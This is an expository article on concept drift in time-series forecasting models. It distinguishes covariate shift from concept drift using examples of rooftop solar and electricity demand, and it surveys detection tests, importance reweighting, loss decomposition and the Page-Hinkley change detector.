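# Concept Drift in Forecasting Models: Detecting Change in Data Streams and Updating Without Old Data

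## Data streams, forecasts and the kinds of change in them

Concept drift is a change over time in the relation between a predictive model's inputs and the outcome it predicts. A model fitted to last year's data reflects last year's relation, so its errors grow when that relation changes. Machine-learning researchers have written about the problem since at least 1986, mostly for classifiers such as spam filters, fraud alarms and credit scores. Forecasting models, which predict future values of a quantity such as electricity demand or road traffic, have the added problem that the outcome of a forecast arrives late. Much of the research is about detecting a change and working out whether the inputs or the relation changed. Other research is about updating a model when its original training data no longer exists or belongs to someone else.

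A data stream is an endless sequence of observations that arrive in time order. In *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation*, Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues (2013) describe a repeating cycle for models that run on streams. The model predicts from the newest input, and when the true outcome arrives some time later, the operator can measure the error. The operator can then update the model with the new input and outcome or leave it unchanged. They add that each cycle must take less time than the gap between observations, and that memory use must stay under a fixed limit however long the stream runs.

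A forecaster predicts several future values from a stretch of recent ones. In the notation of *Proactive Model Adaptation Against Concept Drift for Online Time Series Forecasting* (Zhao and Shen, 2024), $v_t$ stands for the values that arrive at time $t$. The input is the lookback window $X_t = [v_{t-L+1}, \dots, v_t]$, the $L$ most recent observations. The outcome is $Y_t = [v_{t+1}, \dots, v_{t+H}]$, the next $H$ observations, where $H$ is the forecast horizon. For example, an hourly demand forecaster with $L = 168$ and $H = 24$ predicts the next day from the past week. The input can also include other series, such as temperature. Training picks the parameters that minimise the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between forecast and outcome.

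### Two factors of one distribution

Write $P(X, Y)$ for the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes, that is, how often each combination of the two occurs. It always splits into two factors:

$$P(X, Y) = P(X)\,P(Y \mid X)$$

$P(X)$ describes which inputs turn up and how often. $P(Y \mid X)$, read "Y given X", is the mapping a forecaster tries to learn. *Learning under Concept Drift* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) points out that any change in the joint distribution, called a distribution change, has to come from $P(X)$, $P(Y \mid X)$, or both. A change in $P(X)$ alone is called covariate shift, and a change in $P(Y \mid X)$ is called concept drift.

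A grid operator might predict electricity demand from temperature. In California, demand rises with temperature above about 60 degrees Fahrenheit, probably because of air conditioning, according to *Forecasting Daily Primary Three-Hour Net Load Ramps in the CAISO System* (2020). A heat wave changes $P(X)$ by making rare temperatures common, but demand at each temperature stays the same. Hannam (2026) reported in *Record renewables output and batteries protect grid* that a heat wave in Australia in early December sent demand to its highest levels ever. Demand can reach such records without any change in how it depends on temperature.

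Covariate shift can still make forecasts worse, even though the relationship between inputs and target stays the same. A model fitted mostly to mild days has learned that relationship poorly for extreme ones, and its errors there add more to the total error once extreme days become common.

Rooftop solar panels change the rule itself. A house with panels uses its own power first and draws the rest from the grid, so the demand the operator has to meet is consumption minus rooftop output. In the Australian Energy Market Operator's (AEMO) *Quarterly Energy Dynamics Q2 2026* (2026), average consumption in the main market was 24,220 MW, up 0.2% on a year earlier. Rooftop and other small-scale solar supplied 2,520 MW of it, up 6.9%, and the demand left for the grid fell 0.5% to 21,700 MW.

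The effect is larger at midday than on average. According to PV Tech's *Australia's NEM sets minimum demand record as rooftop solar reaches 15GW* (2025), grid demand in the same market fell to a record low of 9,666 MW at noon on 4 October 2025, in mild to warm weather under clear skies. Rooftop systems supplied about 15,091 MW at the time, so total consumption was about 24,800 MW. A forecaster using a rule from before the panels were installed would have predicted grid demand near that total, about two and a half times the actual figure.

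The two kinds of change often occur together, and they can reinforce or offset each other. *Mild winter and abundant rooftop solar sends grid demand to record lows* (Vorrath and Hannam, 2026) describes a case where they reinforced each other, when a mild winter and more solar pushed grid demand in one Australian state down to 2 MW. In the first quarter of 2026 they offset each other. Consumption reached a new quarterly record, 1.2% above the year before, partly because of cooling demand in January, but growth in rooftop solar kept grid demand steady (AEMO, *Quarterly Energy Dynamics Q1 2026*, 2026). An operator who watched only average grid demand would have missed both changes.

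Whether solar counts as concept drift at all depends on what the forecaster receives as input. Let $T$ be temperature and $S$ rooftop output. Then

$$P(Y \mid T) = \sum_s P(Y \mid T, S = s)\,P(S = s \mid T)$$

The first term inside the sum does not change, since grid demand is still consumption minus solar. As panels spread, the second term shifts towards larger values of $s$, and this changes $P(Y \mid T)$. If the forecaster also receives $S$ as an input, the same change is covariate shift, because $S$ takes larger values while the rule linking the inputs to $Y$ stays the same. Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, treat this as a general feature of drift and call drift latent when it starts in a variable the learner has no record of. In one of their examples, if severe cases get a treatment more often and also recover less often, a change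 in the mix of severities alters the observed link between treatment and recovery, even though the treatment works exactly as before.

So one remedy for concept drift is to find the missing input and record it, but operators cannot always do that. ISO New England, the region's grid operator, explains in *Earth Day 2020* (2020) that almost all local solar feeds the distribution lines rather than the transmission network, so it does not know what each system produces and sees only the combined drop in demand.

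### Where and how fast the mapping moves

Solar panels produce nothing at night, so if the inputs include the hour of day, $P(Y \mid X)$ has changed for noon but not for midnight. Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Concept Drift*, call this subconcept drift, in which the mapping changes for some inputs and stays the same for at least one other. Their example is a new type of credit fraud, which changes the odds of fraud only for the transactions it involves. The range of inputs affected influences how easy the change is to detect and how much of the model needs replacing.

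An experiment in *Solar Photovoltaic Assessment with Large Language Model* (2025) shows the pattern in forecast errors. It trained two identical neural networks to predict net demand one hour ahead, using hourly household demand from Houston minus simulated solar output. One network received only the past 168 hours of net demand. The other also received past solar output, a crude solar forecast and a flag for the presence of panels. The second network had much smaller error spikes around midday, but the two were about equally accurate at night.

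Timing varies as much as reach. Gama and colleagues distinguish four patterns, and each has an analogue on the grid:

- **Sudden.** One relation replaces another at once. Their example is a new sensor with a different calibration; a large smelter that shuts down overnight would do the same to a demand forecast.
- **Incremental.** The relation passes through many intermediate states, as when a sensor slowly wears out. Rooftop solar belongs here: pv magazine's *Rooftop solar helps reshape energy markets* (2026) gives 25.7 GW of capacity in Australia's main market at the end of one quarter and 26.4 GW at the end of the next.
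- **Gradual.** The old and new relations alternate, and the new one takes over. Suppose a utility tries a new evening tariff on a few days a month, then on more, until it applies every day.
- **Recurring.** An earlier relation comes back, as when factories close for the same holiday weeks each summer.

The word "gradual" has two meanings in work on drift. Webb and colleagues use it for any transition in which the distribution changes only a little over any short period. Gama and colleagues use it for what Webb and colleagues call probabilistic drift, in which the stream alternates between the old and new distributions. The distribution at time $t$ is then a mixture, $(1 - f_t)\,P_{\text{old}} + f_t\,P_{\text{new}}$, and the weight $f_t$ rises from 0 to 1. From here on, "gradual" has the meaning Gama and colleagues give it.

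Webb and colleagues also distinguish the magnitude of a drift, which is the distance between the distributions at its start and end, from its path length, which is the total distance covered on the way. AEMO's figures for the second quarter of 2026 suggest why both matter. Daytime grid demand, which solar had been pushing down, grew in that quarter because home batteries charging at midday, industry and data centres added more demand than new panels removed. A relation that falls for some years and then partly recovers has a long path and a small magnitude. Comparing only the first and last years will show little difference, but a model fitted in between will still have been wrong.

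Some unusual data call for no model update. Gama and colleagues do not count an outlier, a single anomalous reading, as drift. Webb and colleagues put a short run of unusual data, such as an online shop's sales during a one-day discount, in a separate class called blip drift. They warn that a model that adapts to a blip may lose accuracy after the blip ends.

### Rival names for the same changes

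Researchers do not agree on what "concept drift" means. Gama and colleagues formally define it as any change in $P(X, Y)$, then call a change in the mapping from $X$ to $Y$ "real" concept drift and a change in $P(X)$ "virtual" drift. They also list several earlier meanings of "virtual drift". Widmer and Kubat, who introduced the term in 1993, used it for cases where the learner's data were incomplete but nothing in the world had changed.

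Forecasting papers also use the term "concept drift" inconsistently. *OneNet* (Zhang, Wen and colleagues, 2023) uses it for unknown changes in the data distribution generally, as do Zhao and Shen. *Tackling Time-Series Forecasting Generalization via Mitigating Concept Drift* (Zhao, Liu and Prakash, 2025) reserves it for a change in the mapping while the distributions of the individual series stay fixed.

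| Work | What "concept drift" covers | Name for a change in $P(X)$ alone |
|---|---|---|
| Gama and colleagues | Any change in $P(X, Y)$; "real" if the mapping changes | Virtual drift |
| Webb and colleagues | Any change in $P(X, Y)$; "class drift" if the mapping changes | Pure covariate drift |
| Lu and colleagues | Any change in $P(X, Y)$ | Virtual drift |
| Barboza and colleagues | Any change in $P(X, Y)$; "real" or "distributional shift" if the mapping changes | Virtual drift or covariate shift |
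| Zhao and Shen; Zhang and colleagues | Any change in the data distribution | Also concept drift |
| Zhao and colleagues | A change in the mapping, with $P(X)$ fixed | Temporal shift |
| Usage from here on | A change in the mapping, whether or not $P(X)$ also changes | Covariate shift |

The difference affects how to read results, because a method that outperforms others "under concept drift" in the wide sense may have been tested only on changes in the level of its inputs. The sections below use the narrow sense in the last row, even for works that use the wide one.

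### Feedback delay

In forecasting, outcomes arrive later than the inputs used to predict them. Zhao and Shen illustrate the delay with a forecast horizon of $H = 3$. At time 5, the forecaster uses the values up to $v_5$ to predict $v_6$, $v_7$ and $v_8$, so the operator can't tell how good the whole forecast was until time 8.

| Time | Known part of $Y_5 = [v_6, v_7, v_8]$ | Newest complete training pair |
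|---|---|---|
| 5 | Nothing | $(X_2, Y_2)$, with $Y_2 = [v_3, v_4, v_5]$ |
| 6 | $v_6$ | $(X_3, Y_3)$ |
| 7 | $v_6, v_7$ | $(X_4, Y_4)$ |
| 8 | All of it | $(X_5, Y_5)$ |

For a forecast horizon of $H$ steps, the newest complete pair of inputs and outcomes at time $t$ is $(X_{t-H}, Y_{t-H})$, as Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *Unmix Drift*. With hourly data and a one-week horizon, a model that trains on complete outcomes always learns from a forecast made a week ago. Newer inputs are available, but without their outcomes they cannot be used to detect a change in the mapping from inputs to outcomes.

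To measure the effect of the delay, Zhao and Shen compared two ways to update three forecasters on five recorded data sets. The first allowed for the delay and trained on $(X_{t-H}, Y_{t-H})$. The second trained on $(X_{t-1}, Y_{t-1})$, which is impossible in real use. The first method's MSE was 107% higher on average, and the gap tended to widen with the horizon. Zhao and Shen attributed the difference to drift during the delay, but that is probably only part of the explanation. $Y_{t-1}$ runs from $v_t$ to $v_{t+H-1}$, so it contains all but one of the values the model is about to predict, and some of the second method's advantage must come from having trained on those values. Using values that would not yet be known is called leakage.

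*Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift* (2026) varies the delay from a single step to $2H$ while keeping current inputs available. Accuracy worsened as the delay grew, so the delay does harm forecasts, though 107% is a poor estimate of how much.

### Fresh inputs and updates

New data can affect a forecast through the model's input or through its parameters. At time 6, the value $v_6$ enters the lookback window and the oldest value drops out, so the forecast changes even though the parameters stay the same. An update uses new data to change the parameters.

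Recent inputs can compensate for much of the drift in a data stream. If solar panels have lowered grid demand at noon, a model that receives last week's demand can forecast lower demand at noon tomorrow. The panels have changed the relation between temperature and demand, but they may have changed the relation between last week's demand and tomorrow's much less. Recent inputs are not always enough, however. The solar-blind network in the Houston experiment received a full week of net demand and still made its large errors around midday.

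*Towards Principled Test-Time Adaptation for Time Series Forecasting* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of using newly arrived values. In its most common case, 96 new values arrive after a forecaster issues a forecast. One method uses them to adjust small calibration modules around the fixed forecaster, then reissues the rest of the original forecast. The other simply reruns the forecaster with the 96 values in its lookback window. On the future steps that both forecasts covered, the plain rerun generally had lower error across several data sets, horizons and forecasters. A working system can do both, so updates may still help, but an update should have to beat a fixed model with fresh inputs, because one with stale inputs is too easy to beat.

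The boundary between the routes has also become less clear. The method of Li and colleagues compares the current input with the latest complete pair of input and outcome, and uses the difference to temporarily rescale some parameters before the new outcome is known. This is an update, since parameters change, but an input triggers it. Pretrained forecasters, which are large models trained on many time series and then applied unchanged to new ones, have encouraged a different compromise. In *Lightweight Online Adaption for Time Series Foundation Model Forecasts*, Lee, Toner and colleagues (2025) keep the large model fixed, fit a small linear forecaster to the incoming stream, and average the two forecasts with weights that depend on recent errors. *A Survey of Post-Training in Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) describes a wider move towards small trainable modules of this kind, because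 unrestricted updates can fit noise and damage what the large model already does well.

Lee and colleagues give another reason to avoid changing the large model: neural networks tend to lose accuracy on earlier conditions when they train only on new data, and the known remedies require retraining on large amounts of historical data. That data is often unavailable. Storage costs money, and an endless stream outgrows any fixed storage. Laws or contracts may require the holder to delete records, or forbid moving them to where training happens. Someone else may also hold the data. For example, the developers of a pretrained forecaster may have trained it on billions of points and need not release them with the model.

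## Telling covariate shift from concept drift: proofs and measurements

When forecasts get worse, the right response depends on which factor of $P(X, Y) = P(X)\,P(Y \mid X)$ has changed. If only the input distribution $P(X)$ has changed, the old examples still follow the right rule, and refitting with more weight on the relevant ones may be enough. If the mapping $P(Y \mid X)$ has changed, some of those examples are now wrong, and only new outcomes can correct them. There is a short proof that, in general, operators can't tell the two cases apart from the inputs alone. This matters because inputs are available immediately but outcomes arrive late.

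### What the inputs cannot reveal

Suppose a monitor computes a statistic $s(X_1, \dots, X_n)$ from $n$ inputs and raises an alarm when the result falls in some set $A$. If the inputs have joint distribution $Q$, the chance of an alarm is $Q(s \in A)$. Any change in $P(Y \mid X)$ that leaves $Q$ the same also leaves this chance the same, because $s$ is computed only from the inputs. The chance of detecting the drift therefore equals the false-alarm rate. A monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate has a 1% chance of detecting it, which is no better than raising alarms at random 1% of the time.

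The proof holds for any $s$, whether an average or the output of a large neural network. It also covers a fixed model's forecasts and stated confidence, since both are functions of the inputs.

In *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, Solozobov (2026) altered repayment outcomes in an 11-year record of 1.37 million loans, left the borrowers' features unchanged, and recomputed four monitors of features, scores and model confidence. None of the four changed at all in any time window. This was guaranteed because the monitors don't use outcomes, so the experiment checks the code more than the theory. In *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this limit at the outset. Their detector can find a change in the inputs, including one that accompanies a change in the mapping from inputs to outcomes,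 but it cannot tell whether the mapping changed too.

Forecasters are better placed than lenders to detect concept drift from inputs, because their outcomes soon become inputs. Suppose a series follows $v_{t+1} = \phi v_t + \varepsilon_t$, where $\varepsilon_t$ is random noise, and a forecaster receives only the latest value. If $\phi$ flips from 0.8 to −0.8, the relationship between input and outcome changes sign. Each individual input has the same distribution as before, because the variance of $v_t$ depends on $\phi$ only through $\phi^2$. But successive inputs now tend to alternate in sign, so a monitor that compares neighbouring inputs will detect the change. This is consistent with the proof, which applies only when the joint distribution of the whole input sequence stays the same. Zhao and colleagues would class the flip as temporal shift, because it concerns the autocorrelation of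 a single series.

An outside input such as temperature does not contain the outcome, so the proof holds in full until the outcomes arrive. That takes a day for an hourly forecaster with a one-day horizon, while Solozobov puts the wait at 30 to 180 days for card fraud and 12 to 36 months for consumer credit. Even when the wait is short, the mapping from inputs to outcomes may have changed since the newest complete pair. The error bound in *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift* has the same problem, because one of its terms measures the mismatch between the old and new mappings and cannot be estimated without outcomes from the new period.

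### Unrecorded variables

Whether a change counts as concept drift depends on which inputs the operator records, as the solar example showed. A linear case makes the effect easy to calculate. Let $Y = aX + bZ$, with $Z$ unrecorded. Then

$$E[Y \mid X = x] = ax + b\,E[Z \mid X = x]$$

If $Z$ is unrelated to $X$ and its average rises by 1, the average outcome at every $x$ changes by $b$, so the fitted line shifts up or down even though $a$ and $b$ have not changed. If $Z$ varies with $X$, with $E[Z \mid X = x] = m + cx$, the fitted slope is $a + bc$, so a change in $c$ changes the slope.

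Suppose consumption rises by 100 MW per degree of temperature $X$ and rooftop panels supply $Z$ megawatts, so that grid demand is $Y = 100X - Z$ plus a constant. Hot days are sunny, and the panels produce 20 MW more for each extra degree. A model that receives only temperature learns a slope of 80. If the number of panels triples, the slope falls to 40, and the operator may wrongly conclude that customers have become less sensitive to heat. If the model also receives $Z$, its coefficients are 100 and −1 both before and after the change.

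Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, point out that a shift in a hidden variable that affects both $X$ and $Y$ can change $P(X)$ and $P(Y \mid X)$ at once. In their simulation, $Y$ rose with $X$ within each environment (a setting that supplied data). But the hidden variable's average differed between environments, so a linear regression on the pooled data learned that $Y$ falls as $X$ rises. Adding summaries of each environment's inputs, such as the mean and quantiles of $X$, corrected the direction. Adding a recorded stand-in for the hidden variable improved the regression further. A forecaster's lookback window probably also carries some information about the hidden variable.

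### Reweighting old examples

Covariate shift has a standard correction, which Hidetoshi Shimodaira set out in 2000. Fit the model to the old examples again, but multiply each one's contribution to the training loss by

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}$$

where $p_{\text{old}}$ and $p_{\text{new}}$ are the densities of the inputs before and after the shift. For any loss $\ell$, the weighted average over the old distribution equals the plain average over the new one:

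$$E_{\text{old}}[w(X)\,\ell(X, Y)] = \int p_{\text{old}}(x)\,\frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}\,E[\ell \mid x]\,dx = E_{\text{new}}[\ell(X, Y)]$$

The last step assumes that $E[\ell \mid x]$ is the same in both periods, which holds if $P(Y \mid X)$ has not changed. The division also needs $p_{\text{old}}(x) > 0$ wherever new inputs occur.

If a model was trained on 900 mild days and 100 hot ones, and hot days then become half of all days, each mild training day gets weight $0.5 / 0.9 \approx 0.56$ and each hot one gets $0.5 / 0.1 = 5$. If the model's mean squared error is 4 on mild days and 25 on hot ones, its average over the training days is 6.1. The weighted average is 14.5, which is the error the model will have under the new mix, and calculating it requires no new outcomes.

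The correction makes the estimates noisier, because a few examples now count for a lot. A common measure of this is the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{1000^2}{900 \times 0.56^2 + 100 \times 5^2} \approx 360$$

So the 1,000 weighted days carry about as much information as 360 unweighted ones. If the record had held only 10 hot days, each would have weight 50 and the effective sample size would fall to about 40. Weighting is not always worth this added noise. A model flexible enough to represent the true mapping can learn it from unweighted data, and Reddy and colleagues cite a proof that ordinary maximum likelihood is then the best choice in the worst case. Weighting helps when a model is too simple to be accurate everywhere and must trade accuracy on some inputs for accuracy on others.

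In practice the two densities are unknown, and they are hard to estimate when a lookback window has hundreds of entries. The usual workaround is to train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of each and gives an input $x$ probability $\pi(x)$ of being new, the weight for that input is $\pi(x) / (1 - \pi(x))$.

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, tried reweighting on US census data with a model that predicts whether a person has a job. When trained on a sample with too many people aged 25 or under, the model was right for 69% of the general population. Refitting it on reweighted data raised that to 80%. They then trained a model only on people aged 25 or under, so there were no older people to give more weight. Its accuracy was 66%, and a new sample from all ages was needed to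 raise it to 73%.

Reweighting also requires the old examples, or a stored summary that kept hot and mild days separate. Even with that data, reweighting cannot correct concept drift. If solar panels have cut demand on hot days by 2,000 MW, giving the old hot days five times the weight makes the model learn the old, higher demand more precisely.

The overlap condition affects the definitions too. If no day in the old record was above 35 degrees, the data cannot show whether the mapping at 40 degrees has changed. Chen and Xia (2026) prove in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* that without overlap, the usual measure of concept drift, an average gap between the two mappings, can take arbitrary values. Their replacement uses optimal transport, which finds how to turn the old input distribution into the new one with the least total movement. This pairs each old input with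 new inputs, mostly nearby ones, and their measure is the average difference between the outcome distributions of the pairs.

The replacement always has a value, but it can be misleading. Suppose demand always rises by 100 MW per degree, and temperatures move from a range of 10–20 degrees to one of 30–40. The paired days are 20 degrees apart on average, so the measure gives a drift of 2,000 MW even though the mapping has not changed. The measure still serves its main purpose, which is to bound a model's error on new data, but it is a poor test for concept drift in the narrow sense.

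### Drift as dependence on time

Most descriptions of drift compare an old period with a new one, which requires choosing where to divide them. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024), in *One or two things we know about concept drift*, avoid this choice by treating the time of an observation as a random variable $T$. They prove that the distribution changes over time if and only if the data and $T$ are statistically dependent. A detector can then test whether data and time are independent, without comparing two windows. For example, a model trained to predict the date from the data should do no better than chance if nothing has changed.

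Concept drift has a matching definition: $Y$ still depends on $T$ once $X$ is known. If the temperature is 35 degrees and the year still helps to predict demand, the mapping has moved. The two parts add up, by the chain rule for mutual information $I$, a measure of dependence that is zero only for independent variables:

$$I(X, Y; T) = I(X; T) + I(Y; T \mid X)$$

The first term on the right is the change in the inputs, and the second is concept drift. Reddy and colleagues use the same two terms to measure differences between environments.

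Forecasters need care in applying this work because Hinder and colleagues assume independent observations and explicitly distinguish their setting from a time series, where each value can depend on the one before. A demand series that wanders slowly around a fixed average will look dependent on time in any short record, even though the process generating it never changes.

Another approach is to watch the model's loss, which is what the operator ultimately cares about. Hinder and colleagues argue that loss is only loosely connected to concept drift, and that the connection depends heavily on the type of model. Concept drift can leave the loss unchanged. Suppose a forecaster is always 300 MW too low at noon, and new solar panels then cut noon demand by 600 MW. The forecasts are now 300 MW too high, but the mean squared error is the same. The loss can also rise when the mapping has not changed,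 as in the hot-day example, where the error rose from 6.1 to 14.5.

If demand at each temperature keeps the same average but becomes more erratic, $P(Y \mid X)$ has changed, so this is concept drift by definition. The loss goes up, but updating a model that already forecasts the average will not reduce it, because that forecast is still the best available.

### Testing for each change as the data arrive

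*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) combines reweighting with a sequential test, which runs continuously and can raise an alarm at any time. It separates covariate shift from concept drift, as far as outcomes allow, in four steps.

1. Measure how far the model's prediction missed the new outcome, and rank that error among the errors on a stored set of earlier examples. The share of larger errors is a p-value, so a surprisingly large miss gives a p-value near 0. If nothing has changed, p-values fall evenly between 0 and 1.
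2. Bet against that evenness. A bettor starts with a wealth of 1, and a bet on small p-values multiplies the wealth by $1 - (p - 0.5)$. A p-value of 0.02 multiplies it by 1.48, and one of 0.98 by 0.52. When p-values fall evenly, the average multiplier is 1 and the bettor has no way to profit on average.
3. Raise an alarm when the wealth reaches a threshold $c$. By a result known as Ville's inequality, the chance that this ever happens without a real change is at most $1/c$, however long the stream runs. For $c = 100$ that is 1%, and twelve p-values of 0.02 in a row would be enough to get there. The actual method spreads its stake over several bets.
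4. Run a second test of the same type on the inputs alone. When it finds a shift, start weighting the stored errors by an estimate of $p_{\text{new}}(x) / p_{\text{old}}(x)$.

The weights stop the main test from raising an alarm over a shift that reweighting can account for. In the example of mild and hot days, suppose every hot-day error is larger than every mild-day error. Hot days make up 10% of the stored record, and half of them have larger errors than a typical hot day, so a typical hot-day error has a p-value of about 0.05. A run of hot days would soon set off the alarm. With the weights, hot days count for half of the stored record, and the same error has a p-value of about 0.25.

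Prinster and colleagues read the two tests together:

| Test on inputs alone | Weighted test on errors | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Detects a change | No alarm | Mild covariate shift, which the weights absorb |
| Detects a change | Alarm | Covariate shift too extreme for the weights |
| No change | Alarm | Concept drift |

The middle row is the weak point. A heat wave in the same month as a surge in solar installations would set off both tests, and the table would attribute the whole change to the inputs. The weighted test has a joint null hypothesis, that the mapping is unchanged and the weights are correct, so an alarm alone does not show which part is false.

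On three recorded data sets with artificial concept drift, the method took an average of 116, 190 and 173 observations to raise the alarm. At the same 1% false-alarm rate, a competing method that tracks how often outcomes fall outside the model's prediction intervals took 537, 603 and 803. The gap was much smaller under a looser standard, which limits how often false alarms occur rather than the chance of ever raising one. Under that standard, the method took 102, 156 and 143 observations, and the competing method took 111, 154 and 193.

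The guarantee does not carry over directly to forecasting. Prinster and colleagues corrected their theory after publication by adding a condition missing from the original theorem. Once the values of the past observations are known, their order must not help predict the next one. Their covariate-shift test meets this condition by assuming independent draws. A demand series violates it, because yesterday's value helps predict today's more than last month's does. Forecast errors are usually less dependent than the series itself, but multi-step forecasts made an hour apart predict mostly the same outcomes, so their errors are correlated. The 1% should therefore be treated as a target to check on each stream. General change detectors such as ADWIN, which do not try to separate covariate shift from concept drift, face a similar problem.

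Operators who can wait for a batch of outcomes have simpler options. *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (2022) offers separate tests for changes in $X$, $Y$, $Y$ given $X$ and the other combinations, and measures these changes on a comparable scale so that users can see which is largest.

### Splitting a loss of accuracy

A test can establish that the mapping has moved, but it doesn't show how much of the damage the move caused. Cai and colleagues divide the rise in loss into parts. Let $P$ be the old distribution and $Q$ the new one, and write $R_P(x)$ and $R_Q(x)$ for the model's average loss at input $x$ under the old and new mappings. The two can only be compared at inputs that occur in both periods, so the method defines a shared input distribution $S$, with density proportional to $p(x)\,q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))$. The rise in loss is then the sum of three differences:

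$$\underbrace{E_S[R_P] - E_P[R_P]}_{\text{inputs, old to shared}} + \underbrace{E_S[R_Q - R_P]}_{\text{mapping}} + \underbrace{E_Q[R_Q] - E_S[R_Q]}_{\text{inputs, shared to new}}$$

The operator needs outcomes from the new period, but fewer than training a new model would take. A classifier that distinguishes old inputs from new ones provides the weights that make each sample represent $S$.

To test whether the split identifies the right cause, Cai and colleagues trained a model to predict employment using West Virginia data that omitted education, then applied it in Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. Accuracy fell from 70% to 61%, and the method attributed much of the loss to a change in the mapping. This is another example of the hidden-variable effect. When education was included, a model trained only on West Virginia data reached 70% accuracy in Maryland.

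They also used the split to explain why a well-known adaptation method failed on satellite images. The method trains a network so that its internal features look alike in old and new data. It reduced the loss due to a shift in those features, but the loss due to a change in the mapping from features to outcomes grew, and accuracy on the new images was no better than with ordinary training. Hiding a change in the inputs can therefore create concept drift between a model's internal features and the outcomes.

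The percentages that come out of such a split depend on its conventions. If the mapping also changes in the example of mild and hot days, so that the error on hot days goes from 25 to 35, the total error rises by 13.4, from 6.1 to 19.5. The shared distribution consists of 79% mild days and 21% hot ones, so the three parts of the increase are about 2.2, 2.1 and 9.1. The second part is the change in the mapping, which accounts for 15% of the increase. But if the mapping had stayed the same, the error under the new mix would have been 14.5, so on the days that now occur, the change in the mapping adds 5.0, or 37% of the increase. The two percentages differ because the third part already uses the new mapping. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the division between the input parts is somewhat arbitrary.

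### How common each kind is

Liu, Wang and colleagues, in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023), applied this split to recorded data. They trained classifiers on five sets of US census and traffic data from one place or year and tested them on another. In 169 pairs of training and test settings, accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points. Changes in the mapping from inputs to labels accounted for over half of the loss in 87.2% of those pairs, and for over 60% of it in 70.2%. (Their introduction says the mapping was the main cause in 80% of pairs.) They suspect that missing variables are the reason, since local economic and political conditions differ between places and aren't recorded in the data.

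The individual cases vary widely. The last row is a covariate shift they constructed by changing the mix of ages within California.

| Trained on → tested on | Prediction task | Accuracy lost (points) | Share due to the mapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City → Bogotá | Taxi trips | 16.1 | 100% |
| California → Puerto Rico | Income | 10.3 | 89% |
| Mississippi → Hawaii | Residential moves | 8.3 | 82% |
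| Nebraska → Louisiana | Public health cover | 16.5 | 62% |
| California → Oregon | Road accidents | 21.6 | 60% |
| 2010 → 2017 | Public health cover | 6.4 | 13% |
| Younger → older Californians | Income | 11.2 | 0% |

The 2010 to 2017 row matters most for data streams because it is the only one that compares two points in time. Changes in the inputs caused most of the loss there, and Liu and colleagues found no other natural shift in which input changes were prominent. This makes sense if unrecorded conditions differ more between California and Puerto Rico than between years in the same place. But this is a single comparison, and the loss was too small to meet the 8-point threshold for the main count.

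Later work has added more data without filling this gap. Wang, Liu and colleagues expanded the same study in *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (2023, last revised August 2025), which covers 8 data sets and 172 pairs. They again found that changes in the mapping were most common, and algorithms designed to withstand distribution changes did no better than ordinary ones. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) examines 7,650 shifts, but all of them are between places.

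None of these studies tested forecasters. Their models received a row of facts about a person or a trip, with no recent outcomes among the inputs that could help make up for a missing variable. A missing variable should hurt a forecaster with a lookback window less, so the share due to the mapping should be smaller. How much smaller is an open question. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Time Series* (2025), a survey, describes research specifically on concept drift in time series as limited.

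## Change detectors on simulated and recorded streams

The tests in the previous section help an operator work out what has changed, but the operator first has to notice a change. Change detectors process a stream one value at a time and raise an alarm when recent values differ too much from older ones. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler, 2022) reports that most detectors either track the model's errors or compare the distributions of old and new data. Tracking errors limits alarms to changes that reduce accuracy, but it works only if outcomes arrive soon after the predictions. Comparing distributions needs no outcomes, but it can raise alarms over changes that don't harm the model.

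### Detectors that follow the errors

The Page-Hinkley test goes back to a method that E. S. Page published in 1954 for industrial inspection. Sethi and Kantardzic (2017), in *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data*, describe it as a running total of how far each error exceeds the average so far:

$$m_t = m_{t-1} + (e_t - \bar{e}_t - \nu)$$

Here $e_t$ is the newest error, $\bar{e}_t$ is the average of all errors up to now, and $\nu$ is a tolerance for small rises. The detector raises an alarm when $m_t$ rises more than a threshold $\theta$ above its lowest value so far.

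Suppose a forecaster's absolute error has averaged 1.0 for a long time, the tolerance is 0.1 and the threshold is 5. While nothing changes, each step adds about −0.1, so the total sinks and its lowest value sinks with it. Then the error rises to 1.5, and each step adds 1.5 − 1.0 − 0.1 = 0.4. After 12 steps the total is 4.8 above its lowest value, and the 13th step takes it to 5.2 and triggers the alarm. (The average $\bar{e}_t$ also creeps up, but after 1,000 earlier steps this takes less than 0.05 off the total.)

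Raising the threshold to 10 would double the wait to 26 steps but cause fewer false alarms, because ordinary noise would have to produce a longer run of large errors. A rise from 1.0 to 1.08 stays within the tolerance and would trigger an alarm only by chance. Feedback delay adds to the wait. An hourly forecaster with a one-day horizon gets its complete errors 24 hours late, so a 13-step wait can become a day and a half.

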